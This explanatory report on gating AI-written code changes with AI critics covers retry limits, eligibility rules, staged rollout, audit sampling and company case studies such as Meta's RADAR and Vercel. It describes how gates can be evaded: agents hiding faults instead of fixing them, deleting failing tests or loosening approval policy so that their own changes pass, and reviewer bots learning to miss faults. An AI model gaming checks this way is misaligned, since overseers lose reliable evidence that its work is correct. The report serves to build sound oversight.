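| Tries allowed | Good changes applied, per 1,000 tasks | Bad changes applied, per 1,000 tasks | Applied error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 630 | 30 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 693 | 57 | 7.6% |
| 3 | 699 | 81 | 10.4% |
| 5 | 700 | 123 | 14.9% |
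| 10 | 700 | 195 | 21.8% |

Extra tries quickly stop being worthwhile. The second try adds 63 good changes and 27 bad ones, but the third adds about 6 good and 24 bad. A person should review the changes that the critic passes only on the third try, because 79% of them are bad.

The real effect could be smaller, because a critic that gives the same verdict every time will keep blocking the same bad change, and an agent that learns why its change was blocked may fix the fault. It could also be larger, because the agent may instead learn to hide the fault. CrossAudit, the system that Dong tested, allows three rounds of revision by default. It refuses edits outside the agreed files and warns the critic when a revision deletes a check, skips a test or adds a catch-all error handler. All three changes can hide a failure without fixing it, much as the invoice edit does.

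The only reliable test is to run the agent and the critic together, with the number of tries that the gate will allow, and label the changes that finally pass. The test should include tasks that the agent cannot do properly, because retries do the most harm on those. The gate also needs to count tries per task, so that an agent can't reset the count by resubmitting its change under a new title.

### How people adapt to the gate

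Engineers also learn what the gate accepts. Wang (2026), in *Code review bottlenecks*, reports that engineers at Assembled, a customer-support software company, began shaping their changes to fit the approval policy after the company let language models approve low-risk changes. Much of this was useful. They wrote better descriptions, added screenshots and other evidence of testing, and split large changes into smaller ones.

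The same incentive can do harm. Wang warns that if the policy is too loose, people will send work through the gate to avoid close review. If it is too strict, they will try it twice, get rejected and stop using it, so the company saves no time and no longer learns where the policy is wrong. Assembled therefore tracked how often each engineer used the reviewer and what share of their changes it approved. These figures revealed very different behaviour that the overall approval rate had hidden, and helped the company identify whom to ask about possible gaming.

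Assembled's gate approves only changes of fewer than 1,000 lines, so a developer can make a larger change eligible by splitting it. Smaller changes are easier to review, but some faults appear only when the pieces are combined. A team can check whether its gate misses such faults by splitting some large bad changes from its labelled set and seeing whether every piece passes.

In the three weeks after the full launch, automatic approvals grew to 43% of merged changes. Engineers still reverted 0.8% of changes, and weekly bug reports fell by 27%, though Wang says the period was too short to be conclusive. The company was merging 2.4 times as many changes as before it adopted coding agents, so at the same revert rate, engineers were reverting about 2.4 times as many. Labels collected before the launch could not have predicted any of this, because no one tailors changes to pass a critic until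 its verdict affects what gets merged.

### Whether the critic is better than none

A critic can do worse than no critic at all, but teams usually compare one critic with another. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Critic Can Hurt*, studied automated machine learning, in which software searches for the best predictive model for a dataset. In each of eight rounds, a language model with 8 billion parameters read the results so far and chose which of 96 configurations to try next. On seven of eight datasets, this search found a worse predictive model than random choice did. In the worst case, the AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.93 for random choice.

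This critic guided a search rather than gating changes, so the result doesn't show that a weak gate would do harm as often. The search kept the best configuration found so far, so random mistakes did almost no harm, while consistently wrong guidance used up the eight rounds. At a gate, random mistakes also do harm. The critic was also a weak model from 2024. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in its place, results on six datasets ranged from 0.001 worse than random choice to 0.006 better.

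The study's control is still worth copying. Suppose the company's tests alone would block 50 of the 80 bad changes and no good ones. Without a critic, the gate would apply 350 changes, 30 of them bad, for an applied error rate of 8.6%. If Critic A also blocks those 50, adding it lowers the rate only to 7.3%, because most of the bad changes it blocks would have failed the tests.

When a gate returns its reasons to the agent, they guide the agent's next attempt, so a wrong objection could make a good change worse. More objections don't necessarily lead to better code. When Dong added one sentence instructing the critic to look for what the visible tests did not cover, the critic flagged 25 of 56 faulty programs instead of 10. After one revision, the share of programs that passed the hidden tests was 5.4 percentage points higher, but the interval ran from −0.9 to 12.1, so there may have been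 no improvement.

### Tests to pass before deployment

A team should set the pass mark for each of these before it sees the results:

1. **Groups:** the applied error rate is within the limit for each kind of change the gate will handle, including large changes, bug fixes and faults that depend on other code.
2. **Old bugs:** the critic blocks enough of the changes that caused past bugs, especially those that human reviewers missed.
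3. **Planted faults:** the critic passes good changes and blocks copies with one small fault added.
4. **False descriptions:** bad changes stay blocked when a comment or description vouches for them.
5. **Shared errors:** the critic catches the mistakes of the agent it will check about as well as those of an agent from another model family.
6. **Retries:** the applied error rate stays within the limit when the agent uses every try it is allowed.
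7. **No-critic control:** the gate applies fewer bad changes with the critic than with tests and fixed rules alone, and the reduction is worth the good changes it blocks.

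## Choosing which changes may be applied automatically

Even a critic that passes all seven tests should not decide every kind of change. The tests estimate how often the critic makes mistakes, but the damage from a mistake depends on what the change touches. A team therefore needs eligibility rules, independent of the critic's verdict, for which changes the gate may apply without a person reading them. These rules use facts that a program can look up, such as which files changed and which bot proposed the change, so a misleading comment that fools the critic does not affect them.

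Applying the rules first also leaves fewer bad changes for the critic to catch. For example, the rules might reserve 150 of the 400 test changes for people to review because those changes touch payments, customer data or deployment.

| | All changes | Eligible | Reserved for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | 400 | 250 | 150 |
| Bad | 80 (20%) | 25 (10%) | 55 (37%) |
| Passed by Critic A | 328 | 221 | 107 |
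| Bad and passed | 24 | 7 | 17 |
| Bad, as a share of those passed | 7.3% | 3.2% | 15.9% |

Critic A passes about the same share of bad changes in both groups, 28% in one and 31% in the other. But the applied error rate falls from 7.3% to 3.2% because a smaller share of the eligible changes is bad to begin with. If each mistake in that group costs $500, the cost rule sets the limit at 5%. The measured rate is below that limit, but its upper bound, about 5.9%, is above it. The gate also applies fewer changes, 221 instead of 328, and people review the rest.

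### Harm, reversal and detection

The harm a change could do depends on where it is rather than its length. A rule requiring human review of every change to the accounting code would have stopped the three-line invoice edit, even if the critic saw nothing wrong. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), Anthropic always requires human review of changes to Claude Code's billing, its automatic updater and the files that control its build.

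Reverting a change restores the old code, but it can't bring back deleted data, recall a payment or make a leaked password secret again. And if a release breaks the updater, the company can't use it to deliver the repair.

A fault also does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed. If the invoice job skips 20 invoices a night, there are 20 to re-enter if someone notices the next morning, but 1,800 if nobody notices until the accounts are reconciled 90 days later. Ordinary tests can miss faults that are slow to show up. Cortex's *A practical guide to risk-based code review* describes a team that upgraded a library to a new major version and only discovered after a week of load tests that performance had halved.

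An eligible change should do well on all three criteria. For example, the invoice edit would be easy to revert, but that helps little while nobody knows that invoices are missing.

### Changes to the checks themselves

An agent that has to fix a failing build can make it pass by editing the build itself, for example by removing the failing test from the list of tests to run. The remaining tests then pass, and a gate that only checks for passing tests approves the change. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) call this a circular verification failure in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*. The change has altered the process that checks it, so a passing result is no longer independent evidence that the change works.

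They studied 26,999 merged pull requests (proposed changes submitted for merging) from June and July 2025, in two datasets of open-source projects. About 4.5% of the agents' changes altered both application code and deployment infrastructure, most often the files that control automated building and testing. The researchers paired each of these changes, where they could, with one of similar size that altered only application code. They then counted the changes that merged without a comment or review from anyone but the author:

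| Author | Pairs | Application code only | With infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, larger dataset | 687 | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, smaller dataset | 80 | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, smaller dataset | 79 | 21.5% | 19.0% |

Agents' changes that touched infrastructure got slightly more scrutiny than their other changes in one dataset and less in the other, where the difference could be due to chance. The more reliable finding is that about half of the agents' infrastructure changes merged, typically within about half an hour, with no sign that anyone else had looked at them.

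Agents' changes also got less review in general. Among contributors with no right to merge code themselves, 82.7% of people's changes received an outside review, compared with 63.6% of agents' changes. After adjustment for size and other differences, the odds of review were 63.7% lower for agents. The study does not show that any unreviewed change did harm, and companies with dedicated infrastructure teams may be more careful than open-source projects. The study covers agents from mid-2025, but the circularity doesn't depend on how good the agent is, and the remedy takes little effort. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend switching off automatic merging for any change that touches infrastructure directories and requiring approval from someone other than the author.

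The same rule should cover the critic's prompt, the alerts that would reveal a fault, and the eligibility rules themselves. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a tool that reads its approval policy from the main version of the code, not from the proposed change. An agent therefore can't get a change approved by loosening the policy in that same change. But the looser policy could still apply to its next change, so policy edits need a human approver too. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) reports that the tool is part of Claude Ship, which Anthropic launched in beta in November 2026.

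The documentation also lists ways that changes can get past the gate. The tool blocks nothing unless the team makes its check mandatory on GitHub. If a project requires only one approval, GitHub may count Claude's as that approval. A rule that lets Claude approve a change does not start a review, so Claude can approve code that no person or model has examined. A team should therefore test its eligibility rules as well as its critic, by submitting changes that the gate should refuse.

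### RADAR's layers in order

Meta's RADAR has the most fully documented set of eligibility rules. It first sorts changes by source. Some come from codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit across many files. Others come from runbooks, stored prompts that tell an AI agent how to do one type of task, such as removing unused code. Adams and colleagues give different requirements for each source:

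| Source | Vetting | Risk score must be among the | Language-model reviewer | Daily cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | Approval of the codemod | (not used) | No | No |
| Codemod using a language model | Review of its configuration | Safest 20% | Yes | No |
| Runbook | 60-day record | Safest 20%, or 50% if trusted | Yes | 10 to 2,000 |
| Person | Role, experience and on-call duty | Safest 5% | Yes | No |

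The risk limits are typical, but each part of the company can set its own. One part has effectively switched off its risk limit for bots and relies on the language-model reviewer instead.

To qualify, a runbook must have had no production incidents, few reverts, few rejections by people and a minimum number of merged changes over the previous 60 days. If two runbooks make identical edits but only one has a history of reverts, RADAR blocks only that one. The minimum number of merged changes matters because a runbook that causes an incident once in every 1,000 changes has a 90% chance of completing 100 without one, but Meta does not publish that minimum. Faults that take longer than 60 days to appear may not count. Once RADAR starts applying a runbook's changes without human review, people have fewer chances to reject them, so a low rejection rate becomes weaker evidence that the runbook is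 safe.

Next, fixed rules exclude bot changes that need extra reviews or that touch open-source code or code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting. Meta has also permanently barred some runbooks because they caused incidents or target sensitive areas. It excludes runbooks with "test" in their names to protect its testing systems. This filter is crude because a runbook called "improve coverage" could edit the same files.

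A machine-learned risk score then predicts how likely a change is to cause an incident. Changes that score within the limit for their source go to the language-model reviewer, which approves a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10, the change falls only into safe categories, and there is no risk signal. The safe categories include formatting, added logging and "defensive programming additions". The invoice edit looks like one of these defensive additions, so the reviewer would stop it only if it flagged the skipped invoices as a logic error. At Meta, the rule about financial reporting would probably have excluded such a change before it reached the reviewer.

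Changes must also pass deterministic checks, such as builds and tests, that don't rely on a model's judgement. An approved bot change then waits for a set period in which a person can reject it. On its busiest days RADAR reviews about 25,000 changes, and looking at each for ten seconds would take 69 hours. The delay therefore helps mainly when someone who knows the code is alerted. For changes written by people, RADAR can let the author merge first and get a human review afterwards. If such a change passes a stricter set of checks, it needs no human review.

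Finally, daily caps limit how many bad changes a faulty runbook can apply before anyone notices. Changes from one runbook tend to fail together, so if a fault takes five days to show, a cap of 10 changes a day allows up to 50 bad changes, and a cap of 2,000 allows up to 10,000.

### What Meta's results measure

By the time of the paper, RADAR had merged 331,720 of the 535,290 changes it had reviewed. The reviewed changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents a fiftieth as often. Experts at Meta examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

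These are good results for the system as a whole, but they don't measure its critic. RADAR chose the changes because they looked safe, and that selection alone could produce such a gap. Suppose 0.7% of the eligible changes are bad, compared with 5% of the others, and human reviewers miss 40% of the bad changes they see. About 2.1% of the changes they approve would then be bad. A critic that passed every eligible change without checking it would have an applied error rate of 0.7%, a third of the reviewers' rate.

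The incident rate has the same problem. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk score with an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. With a score that good, incidents would be about 13 times as common among the flagged changes as among the rest, even before a language model had read any of them.

The comparison is also observational, since Meta did not assign changes to RADAR at random. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the two groups could affect the results. They add that engineers may fix a fault without anyone recording an incident, and that some reverts may be only precautions.

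RADAR's revert and incident rates may also be misleadingly low because they are shares of all the changes it reviewed, and it merged only 62% of those. If the other 38% never took effect, counting only merged changes would raise the revert rate from a third to about half of the rate for other changes, and the incident rate from a fiftieth to about a thirtieth. Some of the 38% probably merged after human review, which would make the correction smaller.

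Meta later relaxed a risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and the paper concludes that safety did not suffer. But the rates it reports cover all 535,000 changes together, so they can't show whether reverts rose after the limit changed.

To evaluate the reviewer itself, Meta would have to compare the reviewer's verdicts with ground-truth labels on eligible changes. The results don't include this comparison, so they give no false-pass rate, good-pass rate or kappa. A team that copied only the language-model reviewer would have no reason to expect the same incident rate as Meta.

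### Intercom's revert rates

In *AI is approving our pull requests*, the customer-service software company Intercom reports an even larger gap, with engineers reverting 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. For frontend code, the figures were 0.22% and 2.00%. Intercom's review agent approves more than 19% of pull requests with no human reviewer, and the company presents the revert rates as evidence that the agent's standards are at least as high as people's.

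But the figures compare who wrote the code, not who approved it. More than 93% of Intercom's pull requests are "agent-driven". If that means written by AI, and the figures cover the same period, people approved about four-fifths of the AI-written changes. The low revert rates would then reflect the work of human reviewers as much as that of the review agent. People also write only a small share of the changes themselves, and those may well be the hardest.

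The pilot is more relevant because it tested the approval process itself. Intercom put more than 100 changes through it and reverted none. By the rule of three (3 divided by the number of cases), 100 changes without a revert show only that the true revert rate is below about 3%. If the rate were 2%, there would still be a 13% chance of seeing no reverts in 100 changes. The agent also refuses large changes, so the pilot covered easier changes than the ones people review. In the first four weeks of the wider launch, 497 changes went from writing to production without human involvement, but Intercom gives no revert rate for them.

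Intercom also points out that people had approved every product change that caused an outage in the past. This shows that human reviewers make mistakes, but it can't show which kind of reviewer is better, because people also approved all the harmless changes in those years. The article has better evidence of what a critic can add in an anecdote about the agent, which objected to a harmless-looking one-line wording change because the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code.

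### Edits to an agent's own instructions

A change to an agent's instructions can affect everything the agent does afterwards. Sechdeva's *Closing the Loop* describes how Salesforce limits such edits. Its engineers write "skills", directories of instructions for agents, using an AI tool that has its own instructions. Once a week, an automated process looks for complaints that human reviewers have made repeatedly about new skills and revises the tool's instructions to prevent them.

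The process runs only if at least 15 new skills have merged, so that it doesn't adapt to one reviewer's taste. It can make at most five improvements and change at most 100 lines. The revised tool then has to pass three evaluations, which test whether its skills activate on the right requests, check the skills against 21 formatting rules, and have a language-model judge grade them. If any result gets worse, the process stops. Otherwise it submits a draft for human review.

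The size limits make the draft easier for a person to check, but they don't limit its effect. One added instruction to skip malformed records could reproduce the invoice fault in every job the coding agent wrote. Human review is therefore the most important safeguard, and Salesforce still requires it for the skills directory. Sechdeva says that the company's automated reviewer is not yet reliable enough to work unsupervised, and that the aim is to remove the human reviewer once it is.

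Salesforce already lets some other changes merge without human review, including edits to evaluation datasets and bot settings, which it considers low-risk. A bad edit to these breaks nothing immediately, but the evaluation data helps determine whether later edits are safe, and the settings may include those of the reviewing bot. Under the rule against circular checks, these edits should be among the last to merge without human review.

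The process changed the instructions in only two of the first six weekly cycles, which Sechdeva takes as a sign that they had converged on the reviewers' standards. Reviewers would also have left fewer comments if they had stopped reading closely, so the company needs another way to tell the two explanations apart. Salesforce has also begun to adjust its automated code reviewer according to which of its suggestions people accept, dispute or ignore. That should reduce false alarms, but the bot could also learn to miss faults that people miss. According to paddo, the Claude Code team has a stricter rule for changes to its reviewer. The team turns past incidents into test cases and drops any new prompt, tool or model that doesn't raise the reviewer's score on them.

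### Should routine human review end?

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus argues that people should stop reviewing routine changes. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, where a named person has to take legal responsibility. He therefore accepts eligibility rules and disagrees with his critics mainly about the changes outside these categories.

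His strongest argument is that human review of AI-written code gives little assurance. The code looks plausible and the tests pass, so a busy reviewer approves it. The testers who let most of the dangerous commands through in Anthropic's study behaved much like this, and human reviewers had missed half of the bugs in CRBugBench. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which analyses comments by software practitioners, adds that AI-written code often arrives without an explanation of why it was written that way. The reviewer then has to work out the intent before checking the code against it, which makes review slower, less effective and more tiring.

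His evidence that agents can take over is weaker. Much of it concerns how many programming tasks agents can solve, as judged by tests, but writing a patch that passes tests is a different skill from finding what the tests missed. He recognises that a model may overlook the kinds of faults it tends to write, and recommends several independent reviewers, possibly built on different models.

Some informal evidence supports using different models for review. In a personal log, paddo found 51 cases in which a second company's model reviewed a change after Claude had reviewed it, and in 29 of them the second model found at least one serious bug. But those 29 reviews involved only about ten changes, and some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews.

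*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes a classifier the team uses to decide whether each change needs zero, one or two human approvers. Changes to some paths always need human approval. From June to September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. Exactly twice as many changes with a 40% lower revert rate would still mean 20% more reverts in total. The team also relies on security reviews, tests and gradual releases, so the figures show that reduced human review can work within such a system, but not how much the AI reviewers contribute.

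Crosley, in *Agents Supersede the Reviewer, Not the Review*, agrees that agents inspect code better than a tired person does, and that a mandatory approval nobody takes seriously is worthless. But he objects that somebody still has to decide what the code should do. An agent checks a change against the specification it has, and can't tell whether that specification is what people want. He would have people put their effort into writing the specification and answering for the result instead.

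The invoice edit partly supports this argument. The engineer asked only for the crashes to stop, and the agent stopped them, so a fuller request would have prevented the fault. But people often discover a requirement only when they see a change that violates it. If nobody reads the changes, either the critic catches the violation or people discover the requirement when they notice that invoices are missing.

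Review also teaches people about the code and about each other's standards. When models add unnecessary defensive checks to other people's changes, ezyang (2025) comments on them because the person running the model didn't see the problem, and fixing the code alone would not change that person's mind. Monperrus answers that agents can write explanations on demand, but he concedes that teams would lose informal conversation and need mentoring or pair programming to replace it. Adams and colleagues consider the loss of shared knowledge acceptable for the changes RADAR handles now, but warn that it may not stay acceptable as RADAR takes on more.

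Accountability is a weaker reason to keep a reviewer on every change. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) says only people should make the final decision to merge, because it is hard to assign legal responsibility for an automated approval. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* likewise says developers will always make that decision. But *Rethinking Code Review* also describes a developer who approves a change after trusting a confident, misleading report from an AI reviewer, and says responsibility would be hard to assign in that case too. Intercom holds the engineer who ships a change accountable for it even if an AI approved it, so a company can name a responsible person without requiring a second person to read the code.

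There is a good case for ending mandatory human review of low-harm changes that are easy to undo and whose faults show quickly, provided the team has measured its critic on those changes. None of these writers compares human and AI reviewers on the same labelled changes, so a team can't tell from the general argument whether its own critic is good enough.

If human review is optional, developers may skip it on risky changes. Atomic Object's *Here's What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment* describes a software team that had agreed riskier changes still deserved a human reviewer. Within weeks, under pressure to deliver, its developers had stopped requesting one even for those. If a team wants people to read changes to its payment code, the gate has to block those changes from merging until someone has read them.

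## Moving from shadow mode to automatic application, and back

Once a team has decided which changes are eligible, it still has to decide when the critic may start applying them. It is safest to extend the critic's authority in stages, because each stage yields evidence that the previous one couldn't. A reasonable plan has five:

| Stage | What the team can measure | Enter when | Leave when | Who decides |
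|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test | Both pass rates on labelled past changes | The labels, limits and test plan are final | The upper bound on the applied error rate is below the limit, and the critic passes the other tests | The critic's developers |
| Shadow mode | The base rate, block rate and pass rates on current changes | The critic and its prompt are frozen | Fresh labels confirm the offline results | The owners of the affected code |
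| Visible advice | How people respond to the verdicts and reasons | Shadow results are within the limit | Engineers' objections are settled, and a new labelled sample is still within the limit | The owners of the affected code |
| Auto-apply for one narrow class | Real consequences, and the applied error rate in an audit sample | Audits, alarms and the off switch all work | A planned number of audited changes shows a rate below the limit | A named manager outside the critic's team |
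| Auto-apply for wider classes | The same, class by class | Each new class has its own evidence | Never, because audits continue as long as the gate runs | The same manager |

An offline test can also show whether a critic is worth building. The backup company Rewind ran about 3,000 past pull requests through a simulated version of its reviewer, as North recounts in *Review is the bottleneck now* (2026). The test predicted the cost, the share of changes the reviewer would approve, and where it would disagree with people. But people had shipped all of those changes, so the test could show little about how many bad changes the reviewer would approve.

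### Why shadow mode hides the verdicts

Reviewers, like labellers, tend to agree with a verdict they have already seen. Suppose Critic A passes 328 changes and reviewers would object to 20 of them, which is 94% agreement. If they drop half of those objections because they saw the word "pass", agreement rises to 97%, but 10 changes they would otherwise have stopped go through.

Hiding the critic's verdicts risks merging a serious fault that the critic flagged and the reviewer missed. A team can avoid most of this risk by recording the reviewer's decision first, then revealing any block before the change merges. The reviewer can then reconsider, but the team scores the original decision. Reviewers who know about this safety net may read less carefully, so the team may want to track whether their review times fall.

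### Agreement with reviewers and agreement with outcomes

Shadow mode provides a reviewer's decision on every change without extra work, but these decisions are imperfect labels because reviewers miss some bad changes. Suppose Critic A runs on 2,000 changes, of which 100 are bad. Reviewers approve all the good changes but also approve 40% of the bad ones, and their mistakes are independent of the critic's.

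| | Reviewers approve | Reviewers reject |
|---|---|---|
| Critic A passes | 1,817 | 18 |
| Critic A blocks | 123 | 42 |

Reviewers approve 99% of the changes that Critic A passes, but Critic A would still lose the team money at this base rate under the earlier cost assumptions. It agrees with the reviewers on 93% of all changes, while a critic that passed everything would agree on 97%.

Scoring the critic against these decisions, like scoring it against old approvals, also counts it as wrong when it catches a bad change that reviewers missed. This happened with 28 of the 123 changes that the critic blocked and reviewers approved. Both the critic and the reviewers approved another 12 bad changes. The team therefore still needs proper labels for the disagreements and for a random sample of the agreements.

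Outcomes, such as reverts and incidents, are a further check on these labels. Shadow mode is the best time to collect them, because reviewers still merge some changes the critic would have blocked, so the team can see what happens. Once the critic can block changes, those changes may never run.

Estimating a false-pass rate of 30% to within 10 percentage points requires about 80 bad changes, or 1,600 changes in total if 5% are bad. At Rewind, which was merging about 40 pull requests a day, collecting that many would take 40 days. A team with a good offline test can need fewer changes, since it is mainly checking that the offline results still hold.

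### Vercel's three phases

The web-hosting company Vercel followed a similar sequence on a repository that receives more than 400 pull requests a week. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes the company's own product, but it gives more detail about the rollout than most such accounts.

In the first phase, which the company calls silent classification, a language model labelled every change as low or high risk. The label appeared on each pull request as an informational check but had no effect. Staff compared the labels with their own assessments of risk and revised the prompt for about three weeks, until it met their accuracy thresholds. A prompt tuned this way still needs to be tested on new changes.

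In the second phase, Vercel's agent posted each label with its reasons, and engineers could click a link marked "Incorrect?" to dispute it. When they were right, the company added the change to its test set. This is an easy way to find mistakes, but it probably finds more harmless changes labeled high-risk than risky changes labeled low-risk, because engineers have a reason to dispute a high-risk label but can merge sooner by accepting a low-risk one.

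In the third phase, the agent approved low-risk changes without a human reviewer, and 58% of pull requests now merge this way. The average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9.

Vercel's classifier labels risk by the kind of change, not by whether the code is correct, so a low-risk label works more like an eligibility rule than a critic's pass. The classifier failed to label 7% of changes affecting data integrity and 8% of those affecting security as high-risk. Two fixed rules provide some protection by sending any change that touches protected files, or 100 or more files, to a person regardless of the label.

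Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that people reviewed anyway. Vercel puts the upper limit on the revert rate for unreviewed changes at 0.6% and concludes that skipping review made no measurable difference. That conclusion fits the numbers, but engineers chose which changes to have reviewed and may have chosen the ones they were least sure about. Sending a random share of low-risk changes to reviewers would have made the two groups comparable.

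The company also decided in advance to end the experiment if the revert rate passed 5.1%, three times the usual 1.7%, if rollbacks passed 7.2 a week, or if the team turned against it. Setting these limits early was sensible, but the revert limit is loose if it covers the whole repository. With 58% of changes merging unreviewed and the revert rate for the rest unchanged, engineers would have to revert about 6% of the unreviewed changes before the overall rate reached 5.1%. The company's separate 1% limit for unreviewed changes would give a much earlier warning.

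### Rewind, Ona and Customer.io

Rewind ran its reviewer for one week in what it calls shadow mode, posting verdicts on every pull request in more than 400 repositories without controlling any merges. The company required 90% agreement before giving the reviewer authority, and North reports that people later agreed with about 99% of its approvals when they reviewed the same change. In the example above, Critic A also reached 99%, and a critic that passed every change would have met the 90% requirement. Rewind's verdicts were also visible, which probably raised its figure.

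North also reports no reverts or incidents linked to an approved change, but calls these early results directional. They cover two weeks, and many of the approvals were for routine updates to internal libraries whose code had already passed its own tests. Rewind's most useful precaution is to link its incident records to its verdicts. When a reported incident refers to a pull request, the system shows whether the AI approved that pull request and what the original verdict was.

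Ona, which sells software for running coding agents, began by recording for two weeks which changes people approved without adding anything to the AI's review. Stark (2026) reports in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* that these were mostly small changes that touched nothing sensitive, and that the company turned this pattern into six eligibility criteria. However, a reviewer may also add nothing because they missed a fault, as could easily have happened with the invoice edit.

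Customer.io, a messaging company, lets its system approve more than 60% of pull requests. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates reports more than 500 approvals over three months with no production incidents, so the true incident rate is probably below 0.6%. Bates doesn't describe a shadow stage or an audit sample.

However, many bad changes never cause a recognised incident. Bates describes one that the system caught. A developer wrote a background job that needed only a user's ID and recent activity, but it sent the whole user record, including names and email addresses, to an outside service that stored it. The code passed its tests and would have run without errors. If the system had approved it, the count of production incidents might still have been zero.

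| Company | Before the AI could approve changes | Who merges | Evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | Visible labels with no effect, then comments that engineers could dispute | Author or automatic merge | No reverts in 671 unreviewed changes |
| Rewind | One week of visible verdicts | Author or automatic merge, but a person for changes written by bots | No linked reverts or incidents in two weeks |
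| Ona | Two weeks of watching reviewers | A person | Figures for speed only |
| Customer.io | No trial stage described | Not stated | No production incidents in 500 approvals |

None of the four describes a stage with hidden verdicts or reports a false-pass rate. Their results suggest that AI approval of easy changes has not caused obvious problems, but they can't show how many bad changes each critic would catch.

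### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is using the same kind of staged release for medical prescriptions. The state has approved a system from Nolla Health that writes initial prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review).

Two physicians must independently approve every prescription before it reaches any of the first 100 patients, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician checks every case afterwards. After that, physicians check a random 10% each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a person. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a different schedule for the later checks, with daily checks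 in the second stage and weekly sampling in the third.

The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. Moving on requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

These conditions are clear, but 100 cases are not much evidence. As in Intercom's pilot, 100 cases with no errors rule out only error rates above about 3%. A system could also meet the agreement target by luck. If physicians would disagree with it in 8% of cases in the long run, it would still have an 18% chance of reaching 95% agreement on 100 cases. The absence of serious adverse events in the first stage is weak evidence that the system is safe, because physicians can stop a dangerous prescription before anyone takes it. Shadow mode has the same limit, because reviewers can stop a bad change before it does any harm.

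The low stakes make the small sample easier to accept. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Nolla's system may prescribe only low-risk treatments applied to the skin, and must refuse or refer minors, pregnant patients and severe cases.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires physicians to review decisions by a Legion Health system that renews psychiatric prescriptions. They must agree with more than 98% of its decisions on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. That allows at most 4 disagreements in the first stage and 9 in the second, so the upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate falls from 3.6% to 1.6%. The office is right to require more evidence as physicians step back.

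A third pilot shows why each class of decision needs its own evidence. Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Under the original rule, it moved to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in total. Those could all have been for a few common medicines, and the system would then have gained authority over the rest with no track record on them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed the rule to require 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines. A coding team that has tested its critic on library updates should likewise test it separately on configuration changes.

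The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) also requires Doctronic's monthly reports to give physicians' agreement with the system's approvals separately from their agreement with its refusals, so that correct refusals can't offset poor approvals.

In all three pilots, the state decides when a company may move to the next phase. Even so, in April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because physicians were still approving every renewal. That is a good reason not to suspend the first phase, but the board was worried about the later phases, when the system acts without such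 approval. The department invited the board to review the agreement figures as they came in.

### What the team stops seeing at switch-on

Once the gate starts to auto-apply changes, people review only the changes the critic blocks, rather than all of them. Suppose Critic A handles 4,000 changes a month, of which 5% are bad. It blocks 330, and reviewers find that 140 of these are bad and 190 are good. The other 3,670 are applied without review. Without labels for them, the team can't calculate the false-pass rate, the applied error rate or kappa.

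An audit sample supplies the missing labels. Suppose the team audits 300 randomly chosen applied changes and finds 5 bad ones. Each audited change represents about 12 applied changes.

| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied, in the audit sample | 295 | 5 | 300 |
| Applied, estimated total | 3,609 | 61 | 3,670 |
| Blocked, all reviewed | 190 | 140 | 330 |

The critic passed an estimated 61 of 201 bad changes, a false-pass rate of 30%. With the same weights, kappa is 0.50. Both figures match the predictions from the earlier test for this base rate, but they are rough estimates. The audit found 5 bad changes in 300, so the 95% interval for the error rate among applied changes is about 0.5% to 3.8%, and the false-pass rate could be from about 12% to 50%. At ten minutes per change, the audit takes 50 hours a month, compared with about 610 hours for reviewing every change the gate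 applied.

A program has to choose which changes to audit, because people would choose the ones that interest or worry them. Vercel's engineers still voluntarily review 43% of low-risk changes, but those reviews can't serve as an audit because the engineers choose what to review. Rewind samples its reviewer's comments every quarter. This may reveal a decline in the comments' quality, but it will miss any bad change the reviewer didn't comment on.

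Auditors work under the same rules as the original labellers. Their batches include some blocked changes, so that a change's presence in the batch doesn't reveal the critic's verdict. Rechecking a few audited changes after a month or two is worthwhile, because an auditor might approve the invoice edit and only later learn about the missing invoices.

The team should audit a fixed number of changes rather than a fixed percentage. If Nolla's system issued 300 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample would contain 30, and finding no errors among them would rule out only error rates above about 10%.

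### The block rate as a warning sign

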